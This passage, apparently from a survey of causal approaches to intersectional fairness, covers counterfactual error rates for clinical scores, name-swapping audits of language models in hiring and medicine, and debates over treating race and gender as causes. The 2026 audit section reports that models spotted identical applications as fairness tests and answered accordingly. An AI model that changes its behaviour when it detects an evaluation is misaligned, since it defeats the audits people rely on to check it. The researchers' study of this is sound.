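The score raises twice as many false alarms about Black women as about white men and misses the same share of both groups, yet both observed error rates make it look worse for white men. Their observed rates are high because treatment saved 32 of them, so 32 correct warnings were counted as false positives and left out of the false negative calculation.

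The counterfactual rates measure the score's errors, not the doctors' decisions, which do far more harm in this hospital. Of the 50 patients in each group who needed treatment, 32 white men got it but only eight Black women did. An auditor would also need to report the share of patients needing treatment who got it, which Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) call the opportunity rate in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*.

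Equalising the observed error rates can even reduce the help a group receives. Mishler and colleagues simulated a school district where 60 percent of minority students who needed a tutor already had one. They then supposed that the district assigned tutors using only a score that satisfied ordinary equalised odds. If tutoring prevented more than about half of the failures that would otherwise occur, the share of these students with a tutor would fall below 60 percent.

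Coston and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated data with two equally needy groups, one of which received treatment more often. Their original score had the same counterfactual error rates for both groups. After they adjusted it to equalise the observed error rates, the counterfactual false negative rate was 58 percent for the group that received more treatment and 64 percent for the other. These figures use average scores instead of a cut-off. They also proved that equal observed rates imply equal counterfactual rates only under a condition that treatment patterns are unlikely to meet except by coincidence.

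### Estimating the missing outcomes

Nobody observes Y⁰ for a patient who received treatment. Leaving these patients out of an audit also gives wrong answers. In the example, the untreated white men include only one of the five false positives but all 45 who were correctly left unflagged. The false positive rate among untreated white men is therefore 1 in 46, or 2 percent, instead of 10 percent. For Black women it is 8 in 48, or 17 percent, instead of 20 percent.

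Wastvedt and colleagues solve this by letting each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who received treatment. Let π be a patient's probability of treatment, given her group, her score and her other recorded characteristics X. The estimate is

cFPR(a) = Σ Ŷ(1 − Y)/(1 − π) ÷ Σ (1 − Y)/(1 − π)

where both sums cover the untreated members of group a. For the false negative rate, Y replaces 1 − Y and 1 − Ŷ replaces Ŷ. A flagged white man in the example has a 20 percent chance of going untreated, so the one untreated false alarm counts as five. The estimate is 5/(5 + 45), or 10 percent, which is correct. For Black women, each of the eight untreated false alarms counts as 1.25, which gives 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent.

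The method rests on three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome of an untreated patient is her Y⁰, and one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.
- Positivity: every patient has some chance of going untreated.
- Ignorability: among patients with the same group, score and recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to Y⁰.

The third assumption would fail if doctors prioritized patients who looked ill in ways that weren't recorded. The auditor also has to estimate π correctly. Wastvedt and colleagues prefer estimating π to modelling the outcome because hospitals usually know more about how their doctors choose treatments than about what makes patients deteriorate.

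Ignorability is much more plausible in a randomised trial. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses a trial that compared two clot-dissolving drugs in heart-attack patients. Neher and Wolfson took the outcome on the older drug as Y⁰ and analysed 30,510 patients. Their method finds groups by repeatedly splitting the patients where predicted and estimated risks diverge most, so the groups don't have to be listed in advance. Six models of the risk of death had similar overall accuracy, but their errors varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Most of the groups the method found combined three or more characteristics. Neher and Wolfson treat these groups as candidates for further investigation and leave open whether the differences are unfair.

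### Summarising many groups

Four groups give six pairs to compare, and 30 groups give 435. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore summarise the absolute differences between pairs by their average, maximum and variance. In the hospital example, the counterfactual false positive rate is 10 percent for three groups and 20 percent for Black women, so three differences are zero and three are ten percentage points. The average is five points, the maximum is ten, and the variance is 0.003. The average weights every combined group equally, regardless of size, but harm to a single group affects it less as the number of groups grows.

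Chance alone produces some differences, especially between small groups. To estimate what each summary would be if group labels had nothing to do with errors, Wastvedt and colleagues shuffle the labels among patients many times and recalculate the summary each time. The "u-value" is the share of shuffles in which the real summary exceeds the shuffled one by more than a tolerance, such as 0.1. A low u-value counts as evidence that unfairness is within the tolerance. They chose this design so that a model would not pass merely because the evidence against it was weak.

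The test doesn't fully achieve this, because small groups also have large gaps after shuffling. If nearly every shuffle produced an average gap of at least 15 points, a real gap of 24 points would pass with a u-value near zero. A low u-value is reassuring only if the shuffled gaps are small.

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to a model that a health system in the American Midwest used to decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to dedicated hospitals. They examined 3,519 patients in six groups defined by two age bands and three racial categories. Transfer was the treatment, and the bad outcome was death or readmission within 30 days. The average and maximum differences both indicated unfairness beyond the 0.1 tolerance. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age band.

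The variance of the differences in error rates passed the test because it did not exceed 0.1, but this is weak evidence that the error rates were similar. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the variance can exceed 0.1 only if the standard deviation is above 30 percentage points. The model was also meant to predict intensive care, ventilation or death, but the study measured errors against a different outcome, so some of the apparent errors may reflect that mismatch.

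### When a group has only a few patients

The COVID-19 study placed everyone who was neither white nor Black in one category because smaller groups had too few patients. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) divided hospital patients by ethnicity, gender and type of insurance into 30 groups, half of which had fewer than 46 patients. The median number of deaths per group was five. Counterfactual rates are even harder to estimate because the weighted method uses only untreated patients.

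Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, start from the error rate for all patients and adjust it for each group:

cFPR(a) = cFPR × P(A = a | Y⁰ = 0, Ŷ = 1) / P(A = a | Y⁰ = 0)

In the hospital example, the overall rate is 25 of 200, or 12.5 percent. Black women make up 40 percent of the false alarms but only 25 percent of the patients who would have been fine, so their rate is 12.5 × 0.40/0.25 = 20 percent. This method lets the auditor estimate the two probabilities with models fitted to all groups together. Records of other patients can also help show how group membership relates to medical history.

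The estimates also depend on a fourth assumption, that group membership provides no further information about Y⁰ once the auditor knows a patient's recorded characteristics. If doctors tend to overlook Black women's symptoms, a Black woman may be sicker than a white man with the same record, and the assumption fails for the group the auditor is most concerned about. In simulations, the estimates remained reasonably accurate when the assumption was false.

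Wastvedt and colleagues used the new method to compare five racial and ethnic groups in the COVID-19 data. It estimated the false negative rate for Black patients much more precisely, even though the score had missed only 11 Black patients with recorded bad outcomes. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who were 1.5 percent of the sample, the confidence interval still ran from 0 to 1.

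### Changing the treatment instead of the person

Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness in terms of what would have happened if a person's race or gender had been different. The error rates in this section involve a hypothetical change only to the treatment. Race and gender only determine how patients are grouped, so an auditor can use these error rates without deciding whether anyone could intervene on a person's identity. Wastvedt and colleagues give this as one reason for their approach, although they also call it "counterfactual fairness", which can be confusing.

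Coston and colleagues object on practical grounds to counterfactuals that change the protected attribute. Suppose a girl is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers have given her less support than they would have given a boy. Her risk would have been low had she been a boy, so a school that relied on that counterfactual might deny her a tutor. A school that relied on an accurate prediction of Y⁰, her outcome without a tutor, would see that her risk is high and give her one.

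This argument works because a tutor is a benefit. But if a high score leads to jail before trial, a score that accurately predicts Y⁰ penalizes defendants for whatever disadvantages raised their risk. Counterfactual error rates don't adjust for those disadvantages or show whether they resulted from race or gender.

### FairLogue

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents free software with three components. The first compares ordinary acceptance and error rates across combined groups. The second translates Wastvedt and colleagues' 2022 method. The third uses group membership itself, rather than a treatment, as the hypothetical intervention.

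They tested the first and third components on records from All of Us, a US research programme that recruits people whom medical studies often leave out. Of 3,880 patients diagnosed with glaucoma, 726 had surgery within six months, and a model used 56 characteristics to predict who would. On the test data, it performed as follows:

| | Patients | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
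| White men | 247 | 45% | 32% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% | 43% |
| White women | 238 | 78% | 28% |
| Black women | 170 | 66% | 39% |

The largest gap in true positive rates was 33 percentage points between combined race and gender groups, compared with 8 for race alone and 17 for gender alone. The larger intersectional gap, which Souligne and Subbian emphasise, was to be expected because single-attribute rates average over the combined groups. The racial gap also reversed between women and men, which is more informative. Among women, the model identified a higher share of the white patients who went on to have surgery, while among men it identified a higher share of the Black patients who did.

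The third component gave u-values close to zero at a tolerance of 0.1. Souligne and Subbian conclude that the gaps can't be definitively attributed to group membership. They warn that u-values also approach zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whatever the model does, and that the results are not causal effects.

That warning is important because the name "generalized counterfactual" overstates what the component does. Shuffling labels doesn't recompute the medical history a patient would have had with a different race or gender. The component also estimates every group's error rates over the same mix of patient characteristics, which largely removes gaps that arise because groups have different medical histories. A high u-value would suggest that error rates differ even between groups with similar records, but a low one doesn't rule out an indirect effect of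 race or gender through those records.

The second component does address treatment, but this study did not test it on real patients. The printed formula for its false positive rate also omits the weights, though the software may include them. Applied to the hospital example, the printed formula would give the misleading figures of 2 and 17 percent.

*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) applied the first and third components to two more tasks. One was predicting strokes in 11,160 people with an irregular heartbeat. The gap in true positive rates was 2 points for race, 3 for gender and 9 for the combined groups, and the u-values were near zero.

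The other task was predicting bleeding in 12,850 people taking common antidepressants. For false negatives, the u-values for the average gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.315. The study concludes that most of the disparities were comparable to chance, noting that the groups' confidence intervals overlapped. But under Wastvedt and colleagues' test, a u-value must be below about 0.05 to rule out unfairness beyond the tolerance. These were all higher, so the test did not rule it out. The data could hardly have settled the question for every group, because only 5 percent of patients had a bleed. At that rate, about ten of the 183 Asian patients would have had one.

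None of these calculations corrects for the fact that whether a glaucoma patient has surgery depends on her doctors and her access to care as well as on her eyes. If Black women who need surgery are less likely to get it, some of the warnings counted as false positives among them are correct. An audit could check for this by using later loss of sight as the outcome and surgery as the treatment.

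## Can race and gender be causes if nobody can change them?

Most of the causal definitions described so far depend on what would have happened to someone if their race or gender had been different, a question that some statisticians think has no answer. In 1986 Paul Holland reported a motto that he and Donald Rubin had made up, "no causation without manipulation". The legal scholar Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation* that the motto allows causal claims only about things that someone could in principle change, even if physical or ethical obstacles prevent anyone from doing so.

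### The manipulability objection

Holland considered three explanations for a student's good exam result. A teacher might have coached her, and coaching can be a cause because an experimenter could withhold it. She might have studied, which is a harder case because studying is her own choice. The third explanation is that she did well because she is a woman. Holland held that this only describes a correlation between sex and exam results, because being a woman is an attribute that nobody could change without turning her into a different student.

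The same reasoning applies to hiring. The effect of race on a Black applicant is the difference between the decision she received and the decision she would have received had she been white. If no white person could have been her, the second decision doesn't exist, so neither does the effect. This would undermine counterfactual fairness, Yang and colleagues' corrected rankings and the definition of non-additive intersectionality, because all three set race or gender to a new value. Jackson's breakdown of disparities and the counterfactual error rates for medical scores would not be affected, since they use race and gender only to sort people into groups.

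The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic in the running example. But a critic would say that no white man could match the rejected Black woman in every other respect, so her counterfactual score of 87 doesn't describe any possible person.

Even people who accept such counterfactuals have difficulty choosing which variables to adjust for. In *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) point out that traits such as gender are largely fixed at conception, so almost everything an analyst can measure comes later and may be affected by them. Adjusting for a person's education can therefore hide discrimination that happened at school, but discarding everything that race or gender might have affected leaves little to analyse.

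### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Rubin himself co-wrote one of the best-known replies, *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011), which shifts attention from the trait to other people's perceptions of it. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what a recruiter believes about it, for example by putting a different name on the application. In the blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Anything that happened earlier can't be an effect of the perception, so an analyst can safely adjust for it. Focusing on perception therefore deals with both difficulties, and it also works for combinations of traits, since a recruiter can perceive someone as a Black woman.

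The main weakness of the perception reply is that it ignores harm done before the decision. If someone had changed the race and sex recorded in every GM worker's file on the morning of the layoffs, the same people would have lost their jobs. Perceived race and gender therefore had no effect on the layoffs, even though earlier hiring practices had left Black women with little seniority. The reply suits claims of disparate treatment by a particular employer much better than claims that a neutral rule passes on earlier discrimination.

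*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* makes a different criticism, that perceiving someone's race is often inseparable from perceiving other features relevant to a decision. For instance, a police officer might see the same movement as nervous in a white driver and threatening in a Black one. An experiment that holds "threatening behaviour" constant while changing perceived race would then remove part of what it is meant to measure. The paper concludes that researchers must first say what just treatment would be, given the social differences that define race.

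### When does the intervention happen?

An intervention that changes perception must specify when the perception changes. Rahmattalabi and Xiang call a process fair if changing how a decision-maker perceives people at a specified time would not, on average, change the outcome. They show how much the timing matters using police records of traffic stops, in which an officer may search a driver, find contraband and make an arrest.

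Rahmattalabi and Xiang estimate that if officers perceived every driver as Black instead of white from the search decision onwards, searches would rise by 5.5 percentage points and arrests by 8.2. If the perception changed only at the arrest decision, they estimate that arrests would rise by 3.9 points. This estimate for arrests is smaller because it takes the search and whatever the officer found as given. None of these estimates includes discrimination in choosing whom to stop, because the data contain only people the police stopped.

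Rahmattalabi and Xiang also simulated 100,000 job applicants who went through an interview and then a hiring decision. When they increased the bias in the interview scores, the estimated effect of gender grew if they dated the intervention before the interview but hardly changed if they dated it afterwards. A later date gives the analyst more information about people from before the intervention, and so less reason to worry about unrecorded confounders. But it could also make a hiring tool that relied on biased interview scores look fair.

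The running example shows this for one person. Suppose Black women have less experience because of how earlier employers perceived them. If the hiring tool had classified the rejected woman as a white man when she applied, it would still have rejected her, because her experience would have been the same. If every employer had perceived her as a white man from the start of her career, the tool would have accepted her.

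The date of the intervention also changes the size of the interaction. An intervention at the application captures only the half of the interaction contrast that comes from the tool's scoring, while one at the start of people's careers captures all of it. Choosing a date is therefore much like deciding which mediators are legitimate, because everything before the date is treated as an acceptable basis for the decision.

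### Other replies

The political scientists Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change. They propose two kinds of study. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, much as Greiner and Rubin suggest. The other examines variation within a racial group, for example by comparing Black families who moved to a new neighbourhood with similar families who stayed. The second kind can detect harm that occurred long before any job application. But the effects of these elements may not add up to the effect of race, since each may depend on the others. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses the approach but doubts that it manipulates race itself. In his view, it changes the conditions under which people encounter race.

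In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed imagining a change to something other than race. They ask how much of a gap between racial groups would remain if both groups had, say, the same distribution of childhood incomes. Jackson's estimate of the wage gap that would remain if test scores were equalised uses this approach. The calculation is useful for choosing policies, but the remaining gap doesn't measure discrimination by employers, because it includes the effects of everything the researcher didn't equalise.

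*Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that a person's economic position at birth may be a confounder that reflects earlier history, whereas their position in adulthood is partly a result of race. Adjusting for adult income therefore leaves out some of the damage that racism did through people's careers, so the remaining gap understates the total.

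Another option is to drop the requirement that people be able to manipulate a cause. The moon causes tides although nobody can move it. Under this view, an arrow from race to experience in a causal diagram such as Bright, Malinsky and Thompson's means that experience depends on race. The operation do(R = 0) changes the model's equations, and nobody needs to be able to make that change in the world. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes a similar position among epidemiologists.

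This reply keeps the full effect of race, including early harm, but it weakens the evidence, because if no experiment could set R, researchers have to support the equations with records and assumptions. They also have to say whether R means ancestry, appearance or the way others classify a person, since these could have different effects. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, and notes that Holland never specified what makes something manipulable.

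### Identical applications with different names

The perception reply is practical because researchers can turn it into an experiment. They write applications, add names associated with particular races and genders, and compare the responses. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the two best-known studies of human recruiters. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with Black-sounding names. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points from about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

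Because the researchers assign the names in these experiments, an applicant's schooling or neighbourhood can't confound the result. The researchers also don't need a model of society, such as an equation for how race affects experience. If they vary both race and gender, they can calculate the interaction contrast directly by comparing four averages.

Language models allow a closer comparison than human recruiters do. Researchers can submit the same application to a model under two names in separate sessions and observe both the actual and the counterfactual decision, whereas a recruiter who has read an application can't read it afresh under another name.

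### Early audits of language models

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random and added a name signalling race and gender. These are the average scores relative to white men:

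| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

The interaction contrast is 0.379 − 0.223 + 0.303 = +0.459 points. A Black-sounding name lowered men's scores by 0.303 points and raised women's by 0.156. An audit of race alone would have averaged these two effects and found a difference of only 0.074. An auditor who looked only for a penalty on Black women would have missed the model's penalty on Black men.

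Small differences in scores can still affect who gets hired. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35 percent of applicants reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

For the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An and colleagues tested four more models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found differences in hiring chances of about one to three percentage points. In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary for the policy site VoxDev, they write that all five models favoured women and "most" penalised Black men, but later say that both patterns appeared in all five.

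Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn texts into lists of numbers, which software can compare to measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They used 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and 120 first names. For each model and each of nine occupations, they selected the 10 percent of résumés that matched best and checked whether one group appeared significantly more often, which gave 27 tests for each comparison.

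| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% of tests | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48% | 26% |
| White men and white women | 19% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 67% | 15% |

Race mattered much more among men than among women, and Wilson and Caliskan conclude that separate race and gender biases can't explain this pattern. The table gives the number of significant differences but not their size, so we can't calculate an interaction contrast from it.

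The result also depends on which names Wilson and Caliskan used. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, in line with the US population. When they replaced the white names with ones as rare as the Black names, the overall racial result reversed, with Black names doing better in 52 percent of tests and white names in 22 percent. A tool that marks down rare names would still disadvantage many Black applicants, but it wouldn't be responding to race as such. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because the replacement names included Wilbert and Bennie, which suggest an older applicant.

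Most audits compare groups with one another, which can't show whether a gap is a penalty for one group or a bonus for the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) instead compares résumés from six race-gender groups with résumés that have no name. The effects varied by model, type of résumé and group. A version of Google's Gemini penalised only Black men among applicants for a human resources job, but that result wasn't corrected for the number of comparisons in the study.

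### The audits of 2026

Newer models have produced different results. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. The applications in a pair differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. Most later models also favoured women. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, similarly found that models tended to favour women and non-white candidates. They suspect that training intended to correct bias is the cause.

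The evidence on GPT-3.5 should make readers cautious about any single audit. In Gao and colleagues' test it favoured men by 1.9 points, while in An and colleagues' test it favoured women. One test asked for a yes or no and the other for a score, and the applications also differed. (Gao and colleagues' own figures contain a puzzle too. One model approved 13 percent of applications in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

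Gao and colleagues crossed race with gender but reported the results for each separately, so their averages could hide a pattern like the one An and colleagues found. The averages can also hide differences between individual decisions. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b favoured the white applicant in 1,382 pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421. These differences nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall gap of 0.16 percentage points, even though changing the name changed the decision in almost 12 percent of pairs.

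Some of those 2,803 pairs may not be violations of counterfactual fairness, because models sometimes change their answers when the same prompt is repeated, even with settings meant to prevent this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of six models used in clinical tasks in which repeating the prompt changed the action in 2.5 to 23.7 percent of cases. Without a similar figure for GPT-oss-120b, nobody can tell how many of its reversals came from the names.

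Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers combined 12 applications each for jobs, loans and urgent medical care with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

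Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, about as much as the largest demographic difference. When the four applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them all equally and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a fairness test. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about the effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker applications, which the models seldom described as tests.

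A mistake can introduce confounding even in an experiment. In one of their follow-up tests, the schedule accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which produced an apparent gap of 0.32 points on the five-point scale. The gap almost disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

These null results concern race and gender separately, and the paper reports no interaction between them. With four equal groups, the margin of error for an interaction contrast is twice that for the overall difference between Black and white applicants, because the contrast combines the sampling errors of four small groups. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the overall difference would take four times as many applications. The data are therefore less informative about harm to a particular combination of race and gender than about an overall gap.

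In November 2026, Young and Matthews published a direct comparison of combined groups. They gave models descriptions of patients in pain, covering four races and two sexes, and compared white men with each of the other seven groups. Some descriptions stated race and sex, while others gave only a name, which they expected to reveal bias that doesn't appear when race is stated. In their larger study of 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. Differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less certain, and the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The configuration made far more difference than the patient's identity. White men received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration.

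### What the names leave out

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names in their study suggest social class as well as race and gender, and their design can't separate class from race. A recruiter who rejects Latisha might be reacting to the class he associates with her name, and a Black woman called Katherine might be treated differently. Using many names makes the results depend less on any one of them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight race-gender groups. But a longer list doesn't help if most of the names on it share the same associations with class or age.

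Young and Matthews describe a study by Tonneau and colleagues, based on 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. This is unsurprising on Sen and Wasow's view, because each experiment changes a different element of race.

Holding the rest of the application constant also limits what the experiment can detect. In the running example, swapping names would reveal the points the tool deducts from women, which account for half of the gap between white men and Black women. If the employer removed those deductions, the tool would pass the test, but the other half of the gap would remain because Black women would still have less experience.

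Real résumés also differ in ways that the experimenter removes. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's contained "repaired" and "competed", and these differences were related to hiring outcomes. A model that ignored names but favoured "repaired" would pass a name-swapping audit, and deleting names from applications wouldn't change its decisions.

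## Can race and gender be treated as separate causes?

If a hiring model prefers résumés with words such as "repaired" over those with words such as "cared", a causal modeller would draw an arrow from gender to the wording and another from the wording to the decision. Some philosophers think the first arrow is a mistake. They argue that in a society that expects women to do most of the caring, this expectation is part of what being a woman means, so gender can't also cause it.

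Even if we imagine changing a person's gender, it is uncertain what else would change and what would stay the same. This problem is different from the objection that nobody can actually change a person's race or gender. Considering race and gender together makes the problem harder, because they must be separate from each other as well as from their effects.

### Modularity

Structural causal models rely on modularity, the assumption that one causal relation can change while the others stay the same. The running example has separate equations for experience and the score, so we can give Black women the experience they would have had as white men without changing the tool's deductions. This raises their acceptance rate from 20 to 40 percent. If changing experience also changed the deductions, the 40 percent figure would be wrong. Every split into direct and indirect effects depends on the same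 assumption.

Modularity also requires that changing one variable not amount to changing another. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues illustrate this with a bird that pecks at anything red. A model can include both an object's colour and the bird's pecking, because painting the object blue doesn't directly alter the bird. But the model can't include "red" as a cause of "crimson". Turning a crimson object blue also stops it being crimson, so there is no separate effect to measure.

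### Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that sex and many of its supposed effects are too closely connected to be cause and effect.

1. An arrow from sex to another variable makes sense only if each could change while the rest of the model stayed the same.
2. Sex, as a social status, consists partly of social patterns, such as which careers people think suit women.
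3. Changing one of these patterns therefore changes what sex is, and not merely something that sex causes.
4. A diagram that shows the patterns as effects of sex breaks the condition in step 1, so its division into direct and indirect effects has little justification.

Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Pearl treats the choice of department as a mediator and the remaining direct effect of sex as intentional discrimination. He would measure this effect by asking what would happen if applicants to a department reported a randomly chosen sex.

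Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that mathematics is "a male-y thing", meaning that mostly men apply to study it and people associate it with men. Such facts help make up the social difference between men and women. If women and men applied to mathematics departments equally often, being a woman would mean something different, so how a university would treat women under those conditions doesn't settle whether it discriminates against them now.

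To support the second step, they compare sex with religion. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, so a diagram that shows them as causes or effects of being Catholic is wrong. If every Catholic went to a synagogue on Saturday instead of Mass on Sunday, modularity would imply that Catholicism otherwise stayed the same. A cause comes before its effect, as when someone throws a rock and breaks a window, but the parts of a thing exist at the same time as the whole. For example, August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere and doesn't cause it.

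Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also imagine a university that rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it wouldn't be like sex discrimination, because earlobes have no wider social importance. If schools and families steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would begin to look like discrimination. They conclude that the groups protected by discrimination law must be defined by more than a shared physical trait.

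The earlobe example shows that social patterns help explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong, but it doesn't quite show that those patterns are part of sex. A virus matters because of the symptoms it causes, yet the symptoms are not part of the virus. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defence of the social view of sex to other philosophers.

They also accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass or reject the pope's authority. This matters for counterfactuals about a single applicant, which change her circumstances but not society. Suppose the hiring tool learned its deductions from recruiters who assumed that Black women were inexperienced. Giving one Black woman two more years of experience wouldn't change the deductions. If all Black women had two more years, the deductions might eventually disappear once the employer retrained the tool, and the acceptance rate could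 then reach 60 percent instead of 40.

A modeller could represent this feedback by adding another arrow from the group's typical experience to the deductions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply that researchers study individuals to learn how social categories work in general, and that at this level the category can't be separated from its constituents.

### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still want researchers to use diagrams, but they propose constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices, beliefs and relations that make a social category what it is. Analysts use causal diagrams to calculate how much of an effect passes along each path, whereas constitutive diagrams would help people ask how the meaning of a group would change if one of those practices, beliefs or relations changed.

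In the running example, the causal model attributes half of the 40-point gap between white men and Black women to the tool's deductions and half to differences in experience. If exclusion from early jobs is part of what being a Black woman means in that society, relying on experience is also a way of acting on race and gender. Separating direct from indirect effects then can't show which half is discriminatory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that acting on sex isn't always wrongful, so people would still need a moral theory to judge the tool.

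The proposal is at an early stage. The paper doesn't work out a constitutive diagram for sex, and it sets aside how to decide what belongs in one. It also doesn't offer a way to estimate anything from such a diagram. An employer could use one to argue about whether experience is a fair criterion, but not to calculate a corrected score.

### Does a better causal model answer the objection?

Alvarez and Ruggieri think critics such as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann overlook an advantage of structural causal models. If the model is properly specified, changing a loan applicant's gender also changes whatever gender affects, such as salary. They call this a *mutatis mutandis* ("changing what needs to be changed") comparison.

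This is a good answer to the complaint that discrimination tests compare women with men as if gender had shaped nothing else in their lives, but it doesn't answer the modularity objection. Alvarez and Ruggieri's model still has a separate variable for gender, which has no causes in the model and has arrows to salary and savings. To calculate what a woman would have earned as a man, they change gender and keep the equations fixed, which is what modularity permits. If lower pay is part of what being a woman means in that society, the model represents part of gender as an effect of gender, however accurately it predicts salary. They do describe such a model as an agreed view of the problem that need not be the only or correct one.

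The philosopher Naftali Weinberger suggests treating names and similar features as signals of gender, which an experimenter can change without changing gender itself. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, he argues that what race is and whether anyone can manipulate it are less closely connected than critics suppose. Mossé and colleagues doubt that this works for gender as a whole, because an experimenter would have to treat names, clothes, education, occupation and social subordination all as signals, leaving almost nothing for gender to consist of. They add that studying perceptions of gender raises the same problem, because perceptions are also intertwined. Gaebler and colleagues, who audited language models with résumés, similarly conceded that it is hard to define what it would mean to change only a model's perception of race.

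Mossé and colleagues' own solution uses two models. The low-level model contains features such as a person's name, clothes and education, and the high-level model contains gender. A rule called an alignment maps combinations of features to genders. Changing a person's gender means changing enough of these features that the alignment maps them to a different gender. Modularity has to hold only within each model, and gender is never in the same model as the features that constitute it.

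The two models must also agree about effects. Write τ for the alignment, I for a change to the low-level features, and P[I] for the probabilities that result from it. Causal consistency requires that

τ(P_low[I]) = P_high[τ(I)]

A change must give the same result whether we make it in the low-level model and then translate the outcome, or translate the change first and then make it in the high-level model. The bird example meets this consistency requirement because turning a crimson object cyan has the same effect on pecking as turning a scarlet object turquoise.

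Gender is a harder case because different ways of changing it can have different effects. Suppose an employer accepts 60 percent of applications from men. Replacing the name Andrew with Anne lowers the rate to 50 percent, while replacing Columbia with Barnard, a women's college, lowers it to 58 percent. If both count as changing gender, any single figure for women will be at least four points out for one of the two changes. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, but small errors can add up in an interaction contrast, which combines the rates of four groups. If each rate were four points out, the contrast could be out by 16 points, nearly as much as the 20-point contrast in the running example.

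The framework lets critics challenge a particular alignment instead of causal models in general, but someone must still decide which changes are relevant to discrimination. Mossé and colleagues set aside the possibility that race, class and gender are parts of one another. They suggest that a modeller could build gender partly out of race in one context and race partly out of gender in another. Each model might then remain modular, but neither would contain race and gender as separate causes, so neither could provide an interaction contrast.

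### When gender differs by race

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mostly discuss race and sex separately, but their argument also has implications for combinations of the two. If being a woman consists partly of social expectations, and those expectations depend on race, then "changing gender while holding race fixed" describes different changes for different races.

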